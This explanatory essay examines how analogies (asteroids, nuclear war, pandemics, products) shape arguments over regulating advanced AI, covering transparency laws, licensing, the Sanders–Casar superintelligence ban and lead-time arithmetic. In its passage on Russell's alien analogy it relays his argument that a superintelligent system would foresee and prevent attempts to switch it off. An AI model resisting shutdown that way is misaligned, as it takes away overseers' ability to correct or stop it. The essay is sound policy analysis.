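# How comparisons with other hazards shape arguments about regulating advanced AI

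## What is an argument from analogy, and where does it enter the debate on AI rules?

Governments are deciding how to regulate advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, present and expected. Nobody has governed such a technology before, so people on every side of the debate reason from familiar dangers, such as asteroids, nuclear weapons, pandemics, medicines and aircraft. The best-known comparison dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction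 Statement Press Release*, 2023).

The signatories of the sentence ranked work on the risk of extinction from AI equally with work on pandemics and nuclear war. They did not explain how AI might cause extinction or propose a remedy. Signing the sentence does not commit anyone to thinking that AI would do harm by infection, as a pandemic does, or that the harm would begin with a decision to launch, as a nuclear war does. Signatories could also disagree about policy, with one wanting only disclosure rules and another a total ban.

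Readers often took more from it than that. The center headed its press release with a claim about the size of the danger, "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget ran a similar headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. TechTarget, a technology news outlet, reported that the signatories were calling for global regulatory action, which the sentence does not mention. According to Bova, in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, separately listed several mechanisms of harm in an email to CBS MoneyWatch, including the use of AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics.

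### How the argument works

People in this debate often use an argument from analogy to get from a ranking to a mechanism or a rule. Such an argument holds that because two things are alike in some known respects, they are probably alike in another. The familiar case is called the source, and the case under discussion is called the target. A disanalogy is a difference between them that weakens the conclusion.

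Suppose a man has shrunk a jumper in a hot wash and expects his new one to shrink too. In this argument from analogy, the shrunken jumper is the source and the new one is the target. Both are blue, came from the same shop and, as far as he knows, are made of wool. Only the wool supports his conclusion, because heat, water and movement make the scales on wool fibres lock together, while colour and shop have nothing to do with shrinking. If the new jumper turns out to be acrylic, his argument fails, however many other features match.

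The British philosopher of science Mary Hesse tried to explain in 1966 what separates good analogies from bad ones by setting the two cases side by side in a table, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The rows show how the source and target compare, for example that two jumpers are both wool. The economist John Maynard Keynes had earlier divided such comparisons into known similarities (the positive analogy), known differences (the negative analogy) and respects that nobody has yet compared (the neutral analogy). The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy, since it concerns a feature of the source whose counterpart in the target is still unknown. The columns show the relations within each case, chiefly what causes what, for example that a hot wash shrinks wool.

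Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the cases must not be known to differ in any property or cause essential to the source case. All three conditions look too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. Whether a difference is essential also depends on the conclusion. People build AI systems but not asteroids, and this difference matters a great deal to an argument about whom to regulate, but much less to one about how early to start.

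In his 2010 account, Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, requires the arguer to first spell out how the shared features are connected, in the source, to the feature being carried over. The arguer must then have reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy, meaning no known difference in a feature that the connection depends on. The shared feature must therefore be the one that produces the feature being inferred. A man who expects his new jumper to shrink because his old one did should first work out why the old one shrank and then check whether the same cause is present in the new one. He may find a difference he had not considered, such as a finish that stops wool from shrinking.

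Bartha's test shows why the 2023 statement can be reasonable about priority and still leave the choice of remedy open. Nuclear war is a priority because it could kill so many people and could not be undone. If advanced AI could do harm on that scale, it deserves the same priority, whatever else differs. Whether a nuclear remedy would also work for AI depends on other features. Inspectors can police a nuclear treaty partly because bomb-grade material is scarce and hard to make, so anyone who proposes the same arrangement for AI has to name something that would make inspection workable there too.

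*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The common complaint that AI looks nothing like an asteroid or a virus is therefore not, in itself, a reason to reject the comparison. Nor does close resemblance guarantee a strong argument. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, yet the warmer planet was probably the better place for life, because cold makes it harder for life to survive.

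Nobody has found a formula for telling good analogies from bad ones. The philosopher John Norton argues that nobody will, because whether an analogy holds depends on particular facts about the cases it compares, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal schema exists. This makes analogies about AI hard to assess, because the relevant facts are often about systems that companies have yet to build.

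### Four uses of analogy

People use analogies for different purposes, and a comparison that suits one purpose may be useless for another. The most demanding purpose is to prove a conclusion, or at least to provide evidence for it. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. The philosopher Thomas Reid used analogy to support a much weaker claim. In 1785 he noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and thought it "not unreasonable" that they might hold life. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, found the argument suggestive because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Disputes over AI comparisons are often similar, with one side stressing that the conclusion is modest and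 the other that little is known about AI.

Analogies also suggest ideas. Joseph Priestley guessed in 1769 that electric charges attract and repel by an inverse-square law, as gravity does, and others could then test the guess. A poor comparison does little harm here, provided somebody tests it. Physicists in the nineteenth century spent years looking for musical harmonics in the light that atoms give off, on the theory that atoms behave like tuning forks, before quantum mechanics explained the light quite differently. In AI policy, people often use analogies this way when designing institutions, such as when they sketch a new international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the physics laboratory CERN.

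Politicians mostly use analogies to persuade. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence, a term that usually means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), quotes Casar's complaint that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison draws attention to a gap in the law, but it gives no reason to think that anything like a kitchen inspection would work on an AI system, and Casar did not claim that it would. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders warned of a catastrophe on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic, which is a comparison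 of size, like the one in the 2023 statement.

Courts use analogy to place a new thing under an existing law. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), Britain's House of Lords held a ginger beer maker liable to a woman who fell ill from a bottle containing a dead snail. The maker owed her reasonable care, since the harm was foreseeable and she had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its faults. The judges compared the cases by the feature on which the duty depended, much as Bartha recommends, even though a lift resembles a crane more than it resembles a bottle of ginger beer.

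When a court rules by analogy, it settles how the law will treat the new thing, whereas a scientist who reasons by analogy can turn out to be wrong about the world. For example, a US law known as Section 230 shields online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if courts liken the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable for what it produces if they regard it as an author of new content.

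### The comparisons in circulation

The chatbot case comes from Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law. His *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five groups. Each analogy draws attention to some policy questions and away from others. The table shows one analogy from each group.

| What the comparison describes | Example | Where it directs policymakers |
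|---|---|---|
| What AI is | An ordinary IT product | Product safety rules, procurement |
| How AI works | An evolutionary process | Unpredictable results, perverse solutions to set tasks |
| How people relate to AI | An animal | Liability for harm, protection from abuse |
| What people use AI for | A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between states, proliferation |
| What side effects AI has | A driver of global catastrophe | Control of the system's values, whether to pause or halt |

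Comparisons within one group can support opposing conclusions. Maas groups "the new electricity" with nuclear weapons, as descriptions of what AI is for. The electricity comparison suggests a general-purpose technology used across most of the economy and raises questions about who shares in the gains, while the nuclear comparison suggests a small number of dangerous objects that few should hold.

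Maas warns that choosing one comparison hides the others, and that a comparison may miss a key trait of the technology or attribute to it one it lacks. Such errors do more lasting damage once they are written into law. In the 1990s, US officials set export limits for "high-performance computers" at thresholds that treated computing as far more static than it was. Maas declines to rank the 55 comparisons and suggests that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair when a metaphor frames a discussion but too lenient when it serves as a premise, because an argument that modest rules will fail for AI as they failed elsewhere can be wrong.

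### The rules in dispute

The choice of comparison matters because the proposals differ so widely. They range from incremental measures, which are rules that reduce some risk while development continues, to prohibition, which is a legal ban on building a class of AI system, for a time or indefinitely.

California and New York have chosen disclosure and incident reporting. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in 2025 and is now implementing it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains the reasoning in terms of an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose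 the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies the means to check. This approach relies on enough evidence arriving in time to act on it, and people who want stronger rules doubt that it will.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework for managing risk and follow it, according to *New York joins California*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Polk. Lawyers at another firm, Wiley, note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers must disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has enacted a comparable law. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandatory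 transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

In November 2026, California's government published recommendations, which are not law, for further standards that the state would set and independent testers would verify. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

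The European Union regulates AI largely as a product. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that begin in stages, sorts systems by risk. Makers of high-risk systems must show that the systems meet set requirements before selling them, much as makers of lifts or medical devices must. Maas objects that the product comparison overlooks dangers that arise during development, before there is anything to sell. The Act goes somewhat beyond the comparison by placing separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

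Licensing goes further because a developer needs a regulator's permission to proceed. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, for example, companies would submit plans to a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced system and would need its approval before releasing one. Casar defended this by comparing AI with other industries. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

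In a 2023 letter, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, cites that letter in support of a newer measure. It also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in early 2026 that they would favour a pause or slowdown if others joined in. The measure, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Sanders introduced it on 25 March, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day.

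The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause the development of advanced AI until the new department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition includes AI that only matches people rather than greatly outperforming the best of them, so the ban would reach further than its title suggests. It would also cover systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors liken to the existing one for unlawfully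 developing nuclear weapons.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though employees of several AI companies had endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported that as of early December 2026 the bill had not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers.

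## How does the asteroid comparison argue for acting early?

People who doubt that incremental measures will produce evidence in time often compare advanced AI to an asteroid on course for Earth. They argue that a danger decades away can still call for work today if the lead time, which is how long before it is needed a defence must be started, is also decades.

The best-known version of the asteroid comparison comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. He offered it in 2019 in reply to a different comparison by Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain.

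### Ng's Mars and Russell's asteroid

In February 2015, Ng, who then worked for the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that people might settle Mars in a few hundred years, and some might then die of its pollution, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the remark at a conference in March 2016, adding that he did not mind other people forming committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016). A year later, he said that sentient AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and complained that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

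Ng's premises are that dangerous AI is very far off and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. The short wording that became famous leaves out the second premise, which is harder to answer.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell asked readers to suppose that astronomers had detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Governments would start an emergency defence project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not know in advance how long it would take. Russell argues that superintelligence could be catastrophic and that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control it, so people should start working on control now, even if superintelligence is decades away.

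This is a good argument from analogy by Bartha's test. Starting early makes sense in the asteroid case because the danger is severe and preparing for it would take a long or unknown amount of time, and the same reasoning applies if the danger is a computer program. But Russell also stipulates that the asteroid will hit, and he does not claim the same certainty about AI. Much of the reader's sense that a worldwide emergency project would be the obvious response comes from that stipulation.

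Russell also thought Ng's comparison was misleading, since hardly anyone expects billions of people to move to Mars, whereas companies and governments already put huge resources into making AI more capable. He compared the field instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This partly answers Ng's point about useful work, because engineers can design life support long before anyone leaves. For AI, Russell proposed replacing what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. He argues that nobody can specify such an objective completely, so a sufficiently capable machine would do harm in pursuing it. Other researchers may prefer a different programme, but Russell did propose work that somebody could begin.

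Russell told a related story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As Henshall retells it in a TIME profile, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying humanity is out of the office. The premises are much the same as before, except that the date is vaguer and the joke is about neglect rather than bad timing. In 2023, after more than 30,000 people had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Russell told Henshall that humanity had "returned to the office".

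The aliens, unlike the asteroid, can respond to what people do, as a superintelligence could. If people could switch off a dangerous AI system, they would need almost no preparation, and the case for starting decades ahead would fail. Russell argues that a superintelligent system would foresee the attempt and act to prevent it, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. The argument for an early start therefore depends partly on a claim about how such systems would behave, and the asteroid comparison does not support that claim.

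### Tegmark's film and Clark's diplomats

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter a month earlier, made the comparison more angrily. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked readers of TIME to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an incoming asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He expected humanity would rush to deflect it. He then cited a survey in which, by his account, half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and concluded that people should be mobilising to steer AI away from uncontrolled superintelligence. Instead he saw "denial, mockery, and resignation", as in *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which a workable plan to save the Earth from a comet fails because of politicians, lobbyists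 and celebrity gossip.

Most of the essay lists excuses, each rewritten as something a person might say about the asteroid. Ng's Mars remark appears under "It won't hit us for a long time". Russell had granted for the sake of argument that superintelligence might be distant, but Tegmark denied it. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently cut his estimate of the time until general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 or less. To people who said that talk of extinction distracts from bias or job losses, Tegmark replied that nobody would keep quiet about a real asteroid to avoid distracting from climate change.

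The comparison fits badly in two ways. Astronomers calculate the odds of an impact from an asteroid's observed positions, so a 10% chance from them would mean something quite different from a 10% chance in an opinion survey. And the scientists in the film know what to do, whereas Tegmark wrote that researchers had so far failed to develop a trustworthy plan for superintelligence. He therefore wanted a six-month pause in training systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to leave time for safety standards and plans.

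Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a calmer version of the comparison in December 2023, when he discussed a paper on asteroid diplomacy in his newsletter, *Import AI 352*. Researchers in Argentina, Austria and Mexico had asked what governments should do in 2023 about an asteroid more than 500 metres across with a 1% chance of hitting Earth in 2036. Their answers included activating United Nations agencies, among them the International Atomic Energy Agency, because a deflection might require nuclear weapons. Governments would also have to agree on a response plan, explain it to the public, and protect space policy from changes of political mood. The researchers thought the greatest risk was that politicians would play down the threat and delay spending money or changing laws.

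Clark found the asteroid problem "eerily similar" to that of superintelligence arriving within a few years. His premises are that politicians are tempted to delay when a threat is distant and uncertain, and that an effective response needs international coordination, which takes time to set up. For AI, he concluded that governments should set up an international working group linked to national bodies already responsible for preparing, schools should teach children about the risks and the science, and researchers should demonstrate dangerous capabilities in existing systems. He remarked that it is harder to call the asteroid fake "if you bring a fragment of it into the present".

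None of Clark's lessons would restrict what companies build. His version also assumes the least about the danger, since the asteroid in the paper would probably miss. Russell's asteroid is certain to hit, and half the experts give Tegmark's at least a 10% chance of hitting, but all three writers conclude that people should act early.

### The arithmetic of lead time

An early start can matter even when the danger is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that a defence takes 10 years to prepare. The danger has a 20% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50% chance within 15, and the chance rises evenly in between, by 3 percentage points a year. If people start now, they finish in year 10, and the chance that the danger has arrived by then is 35% (20% plus five years at 3 points each). If they start in 5 years, they finish in year 15, and that chance is 50%.

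Waiting therefore adds 15 percentage points to the chance of being too late. Yet the danger has an 80% chance of not arriving during those five years, so the people who waited would probably see nothing go wrong and might well conclude that they had been right to wait.

The result holds even if the lead time is only roughly known. If the defence took 5 years instead of 10, waiting would still raise the chance of being too late by 15 points, from 20% to 35%. But the result depends on whether early work achieves anything, as the further cases in this table show.

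| Invented case | Defence ready | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | Year 10 | 35% |
| Start in 5 years | Year 15 | 50% |
| Start now, but work in the first 5 years is half as productive | Midway through year 13 | 42.5% |
| Start now, but work in the first 5 years achieves nothing | Year 15 | 50% |
| Start now, and research shortens the job to 7 years | Year 7 | 26% |

Ng's premise about useful work amounts to assuming that the first five years achieve nothing. If he was right about 2015, researchers who started then gained no time over those who waited. His critics' argument holds if early work is even somewhat productive, and it is strongest if that work shortens the rest of the job.

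The arithmetic leaves out how likely the danger is to do serious harm when it arrives, and what people would give up for the defence. If only one arrival in ten would end in catastrophe without a defence, waiting adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe instead of 15. That would still justify a great deal of research. Whether it would justify banning a technology depends on what people would lose by the ban, and the asteroid comparison doesn't help to judge that loss, because deflecting an asteroid doesn't deprive anyone of its benefits.

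People can also reasonably delay an expensive defence if they are likely to find out soon that the danger is not real. Astronomers were in roughly this position in early 2025.

### How astronomers handled a real asteroid

Planetary defence depends mostly on starting early. Astronomers search for dangerous asteroids long before any are due to hit. In September 2022, NASA tested a way to deflect one by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no threat, and the impact changed the asteroid's orbit. NASA's Near-Earth Object Surveyor, a space telescope due to launch no earlier than September 2027, will find dark asteroids by the heat they give off. Together with the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory, it should discover hundreds of thousands of objects, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

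In December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, and soon calculated that it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4's odds of hitting Earth in 2032* explains that any chance above 1% triggers an automated alarm and a dedicated tracking programme. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the chance rose from 2.3% to 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object that size or larger. Observations the next night lowered it to 1.5%, another night's observations lowered it to 0.28%, and before the end of the month it was 0.004%.

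The asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon when it faded from view that spring. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see it again, but a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, 2026). The asteroid was then reflecting about as much light as an almond at the distance of the Moon (NASA, 2026). The new observations showed it will miss the Moon by about 22,900 km, and the team ruled out any collision with Earth for the next 100 years.

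The odds of an Earth impact rose before they collapsed for a geometrical reason, which the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained while they were still rising. In an example, again with invented numbers, the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 Earth-widths long. All the positions are equally likely and Earth is somewhere on the line, so the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations then shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths. If Earth is still on it, the chance is now about 3%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. When further observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. A rise of this kind is normal, and it would have been a bad mistake to read the rise to 3.1% as a trend.

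Astronomers can do this because an asteroid obeys well-understood laws of motion and anyone with a good enough telescope can measure where it is. Different teams therefore get similar answers. On the day NASA's estimate reached 3.1%, ESA's was 2.8%. More observations make the estimates more accurate, and in nearly every case they show that the asteroid will miss.

When the agencies put the chance of an impact at 3%, they told the public and observed the asteroid more closely. That response is closer to disclosure and incident reporting than to prohibition. It worked because the possible impact was almost eight years away and each clear night made the answer more certain. The agencies were also somewhat lucky. If the asteroid had faded from view with its odds still near 3%, they might have had to decide whether to start building a deflection mission before they could get a better answer.

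### What forecasters know about AI

Forecasts of advanced AI are much less settled. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates sharply forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026). Its main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

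Ten days later, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relayed an estimate from Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress.

| Forecaster and source | Event | Estimate |
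|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano (Mowshowitz) | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without any slowdown |
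| Erdil (Patel) | A feedback loop in which AI makes AI research far faster on a fixed supply of computing power | 10–20% over the next three years |
| Erdil (Patel) | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These estimates cannot be put on one curve because they concern different events. AI could replace researchers in 2027 without setting off Erdil's feedback loop, and the loop could start years before full automation. Averaging 2027 and 2040 would give a date around 2033, which no forecaster predicted for any of these events. None of the events is itself a catastrophe, so to estimate the chance of disaster, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely people are to lose control of such systems or misuse them.

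Some of the disagreement is real. Patel asked both guests, in much the same terms, whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He summarised Erdil's answer as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%. Both have the same published evidence, but they disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research without more computing power, which nobody can yet settle by measurement.

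The forecasts also haven't been converging the way estimates of an asteroid's orbit do. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, the forecasters found that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's estimate. They looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since its researchers would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

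Other experts reject the comparison's premise that a threat is on its way. In September, Newport (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called it "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Andrew Ng's view has changed little since 2023, when he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accuses the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation.

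Ng's figure is about a million times smaller than the 10% in Tegmark's essay. By contrast, NASA's and ESA's estimates of the impact risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 were 0.3 percentage points apart on the day it looked most dangerous. There is no agreed way to decide between Ng and Tegmark, and no agreed set of past cases from which to estimate the odds.

The sceptics' case for a long wait looks weaker than it did. Newport described recursive self-improvement as an old futurist trope. Two months later, METR estimated that AI was already responsible for most of a doubling in one company's rate of progress. That estimate doesn't prove that superintelligence is possible or that it would be dangerous, but it makes hundreds of years an odd planning assumption. Russell complained in 2019 that people who called superhuman AI impossible gave no evidence for that claim, and Newport's uncertainty about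 whether it is possible is not evidence against it.

Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, so uncertainty about dates is not a reason to wait. The AI Futures Project's error in August was to expect too little acceleration. Even Erdil gives the event he describes a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. If that event would be dangerous without a defence, there is a substantial chance that a defence that takes longer than that to prepare would come too late. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a plan.

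### What could start early

Russell's point about lead time therefore holds even if the danger from AI is less certain than his asteroid. It depends only on a serious chance of great harm, a defence that takes a long time to prepare, and some useful work to do in the meantime. Critics can dispute each of these for AI, as Ng does, but they cannot dismiss the argument just because the arrival date of advanced AI is unknown or may be far off.

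The asteroid comparison supports acting early but doesn't determine which action to take. Russell used it to call for research into a different way of building AI, Clark for institutions and public education, and Tegmark for a pause. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow development, ideally followed by an international agreement. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. They could all accept the same reasoning about lead time and still disagree, because they differ over the odds and over what a pause would achieve.

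Laws also take time to pass. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises the head of Anthropic for proposing transparency rules first and stronger rules later while also expecting "powerful AI" within one or two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and California's legislature did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. If legislators started on a stricter law in December 2026 and took as long, they would pass it in late 2029. That would be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, but would leave plenty of time if the danger arrives with full automation on Erdil's median date.

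This is a good reason to prepare stronger rules before people agree that they are needed, but not by itself a reason to bring them into force at once. Astronomers settled in advance that odds of impact above 1% would start a tracking programme, so nobody had to argue about it when the asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared. Legislators could similarly agree now on what would trigger a shutdown order or a halt, and give an agency the power to act. Choosing the trigger would be harder for AI, because no calculation of its risks is as widely accepted as the calculation of an asteroid's orbit.

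Research can start without a new law, and it may shorten the lead time for everything else. Better tests of dangerous capabilities, for example, would give legislators a firmer basis for a legal trigger than a survey. But if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a long research programme that starts now will probably finish too late unless somebody also delays the arrival of advanced AI. Planetary defence has no equivalent of asking developers to wait, because nobody builds asteroids. The satire Open Asteroid Impact plays on this mismatch with a company that brings asteroids to Earth for profit.

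## What changes when the hazard is something people choose to build?

Asteroids occur naturally, but companies build advanced AI and expect to profit from it. People can therefore avoid the danger from AI by not building it, but they would also give up any benefits it would have brought.

Asteroids are an imperfect contrast with hazards that people choose to build. In the 1990s, the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the worry that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* takes up this worry. Linch Zhang, who was making grants for AI safety and biosecurity at the time, imagined a business rather than the weapon Sagan's readers had in mind.

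### A company that aims asteroids at Earth

On 1 April 2024, Zhang (2024) announced Open Asteroid Impact, a fictional start-up that would steer asteroids into the Earth because mining them on the ground would be easier than mining them in space. Zhang called it an asteroid mining safety company that had to "race as fast as possible" to get there before more dangerous companies. Its safety statement copied the 2023 one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but named "human-directed asteroids" as the danger and listed AI among the comparable risks. The parody corrects a flaw in comparing AI to an asteroid, because here a company chooses to create the hazard and could decide not to.

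About a year later, Linch Zhang explained the jokes one by one. The main target was OpenAI, but the fictional rivals DeepMine and Anthropocene stand for DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Zhang, all these companies justified their founding as a race against less responsible actors, without good reason to think they were safer themselves. On this account, each company justifies hurrying by pointing to the others.

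The start-up also has a "Responsible Slinging Policy", which sorts threats into levels. Zhang based it on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to graded levels of danger, and on the disaster levels in the Japanese comic *One Punch Man*. The joke works because grading incoming asteroids does nothing to reduce the damage they cause. The joke is less fair to a company that would really stop at a certain level, because its grading would then reduce risk.

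Another joke has the company worrying about what its asteroids will do to employment. It refers to a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). In the joke, the company's remedy is to teach truck drivers to code, which Zhang considers obviously inadequate even for ordinary job losses.

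One section of the site mocks people who care more about which country builds a doomsday machine than about whether anyone does. Zhang was more careful when explaining the jokes, accepting that some countries might develop AI more safely than others and writing that the argument for national racing "might well check out, but you need more steps". The same applies to companies, because a careful AI developer might find safety methods that others adopt, whereas a careful firm can do little to make an asteroid strike safe by being first. The satire shows that the developer owes people an argument for this, but it cannot show that no such argument exists. In a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, Zhang conceded that the humour was the main point and did not make new arguments.

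### What the satire leaves out

Matthew Barnett wrote the fictional company's section on independent safety evaluators. After April Fools' Day, he commented under Zhang's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was a good joke but a poor analogy. He argued that AI has immense potential for both good and harm, while the company's project has potential mostly for harm. Minerals account for less than 1% of the value of the world's output, so even a profitable supply of them from space would improve few lives. AI that could replace researchers and other workers might transform medicine and make people many times richer.

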